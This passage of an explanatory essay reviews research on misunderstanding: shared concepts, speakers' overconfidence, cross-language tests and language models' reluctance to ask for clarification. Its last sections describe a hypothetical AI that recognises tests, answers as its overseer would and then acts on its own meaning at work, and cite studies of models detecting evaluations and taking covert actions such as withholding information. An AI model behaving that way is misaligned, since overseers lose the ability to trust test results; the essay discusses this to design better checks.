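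A statistical model then sorted people into groups that gave similar answers, without a fixed number of groups. With 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for an animal and 9 to 19 for a politician. Marti and colleagues treat each group as having its own concept. The chance that two random people share a concept is the sum of the squares of the groups' shares. If three groups contained 50, 30 and 20 per cent of people, for instance, it would be

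0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, or 38 per cent.

The estimates ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians.

Participants had little idea of this. They typically expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80 per cent. These guesses were about single answers, not whole concepts, so they should be compared with actual agreement on each question rather than with the 14 to 70 per cent. They were still badly wrong. On a question that split people evenly, the average guess would have been about 67 per cent.

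It is less clear that the groups mean different things by the words. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will still call the same birds penguins, so the word may have the same extension for both. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the animals' and politicians' features. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. As Marti and colleagues acknowledge, they may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. Because the researchers used words to measure the meanings of other words, they faced the watcher's original problem.

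### Feeling understood

The psychologists Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers can tell when listeners have understood them. In 40 pairs, one person read out ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", and tried to convey a particular meaning by tone of voice. The listener chose a meaning, and the speaker estimated whether the listener had got it right. The essay *Illusion of Transparency* reports that speakers thought they had succeeded in 72 per cent of cases, when they had actually succeeded in 61 per cent. Speakers failed to notice 46 per cent of the misunderstandings, and wrongly suspected one in 12 per cent of the cases where the listener had understood. From these figures we can work out how often each combination occurred, as a percentage of all cases:

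| | Speaker thought the listener understood | Speaker thought the listener didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 |

When speakers believed they had succeeded, they were wrong about a quarter of the time (18 out of 72). The student newspaper Chicago Maroon gave this share as 46 per cent, but that doesn't fit the other figures. The newspaper also describes a second experiment, in which 37 people who knew the intended meanings listened to recordings. They estimated that listeners had understood 56 per cent of the time, slightly below the actual rate. Knowing what a speaker means therefore doesn't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence, and the act of speaking seems to contribute to it.

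Lau and colleagues extended the test to people without a common language. They had 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sit back to back. In each pair, one person said 12 ambiguous phrases, and the other chose among four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question or a hint that the listener had been unfaithful. Then 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard recordings of the same speakers. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

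| Listeners | Actually correct | Listeners' own estimate | Speakers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| American | 35% | 65% | 50% |

In 61 per cent of cases, the Chinese speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded, and in 48 per cent of those cases they were both wrong. If they had asked each other whether the message was clear, they would presumably both have said yes. Confidence was little help, since it was only weakly correlated with accuracy (on average, 0.17 for the Chinese listeners and 0.23 for the speakers).

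The American result is less extreme than it sounds because the Americans saw English versions of the phrases and the meanings, so they only had to interpret the tone of voice. The speakers also had to convey a meaning chosen at random, without context or feedback, which made the task harder than most conversations. Lau and colleagues accept that their findings apply most directly to letters, voicemail and other messages that don't allow an immediate reply. But they point out that research on repair rarely checks whether people end up understanding correctly.

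People may overestimate their understanding more when a partner seems to speak their language or a related one. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) reports a similar test, again with translations of the phrases. Italians got 40 per cent of the Spanish speakers' meanings right but thought they had got 80 per cent. With a dialect from northern Jiangsu in China, they got 26 per cent right and thought they had got 54. Mandarin speakers got 30 per cent right with the Jiangsu dialect, which is related to their own language, and 32 per cent with Spanish, but they were more confident about the dialect. Native Spanish listeners overestimated their understanding of the Spanish recordings by 48 percentage points, more than the Italians did.

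### Whether language models ask

The protocols that connect AI agents deal mainly with the generals' first problem, getting the message across. Yuan and colleagues describe how the layer that delivers messages can use sequence numbers, checksums and automatic retries, and can signal whether a message arrived complete. Developers often have to write prompts or custom code for agents to ask what a request means or verify the result, which makes systems harder to maintain and connect with one another.

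An agent could still ask in ordinary language, but language models have tended not to. Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) that models were about a third as likely as people to ask for clarification, and about a sixteenth as likely to make follow-up requests. In 2024, Shaikh and other colleagues had found that training models on people's preferences between answers reduced this kind of checking. Newer models may ask more often. When a model doesn't ask, the user may not think to ask either, because people ordinarily take a relevant reply as evidence of understanding, and the model's fluent answer looks relevant.

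### A partner that feigns agreement

All these confirmations assume that the partner is trying to be understood. People sometimes nod just to be polite, but a question they can't answer will usually reveal that they haven't understood. A more capable partner could work out what the watcher means by "high-risk", answer every test question as the watcher would, and then apply its own meaning at work. To do this reliably, it would have to know the watcher's usage very well, so a perfect score is good evidence that the partner can use the word as the watcher does, but not that it will do so at work.

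Tests need honest answers for a statistical reason. A random sample represents ordinary cases only if the partner treats the sampled cases as it treats the others, as the certification test for software agents assumes. Suppose a partner would contradict the watcher on 20 per cent of cases at work, but copies the watcher's answer whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises each test case independently, its chances of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction are:

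| Test cases it recognises | Contradictions during the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 4% | 12% |
| 95% | 1% | 59% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Language models can often recognise tests. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given one conversation from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, and people 92 per cent. In the same year, Schoen and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Believing they were being tested made the models less likely to take covert actions, such as withholding information from their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

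These studies make it unsafe to assume that a model will use a word at work as it did in a test, although they didn't examine what models mean by their words, and a model can recognise a test without feigning agreement. The watcher can reduce the risk by checking, without warning, a random sample of decisions the operator has already made at work. It could also look at how the operator uses the word with a third agent. To keep up the pretence, the operator would then have to use the word as the watcher does in every case that somebody might later check.
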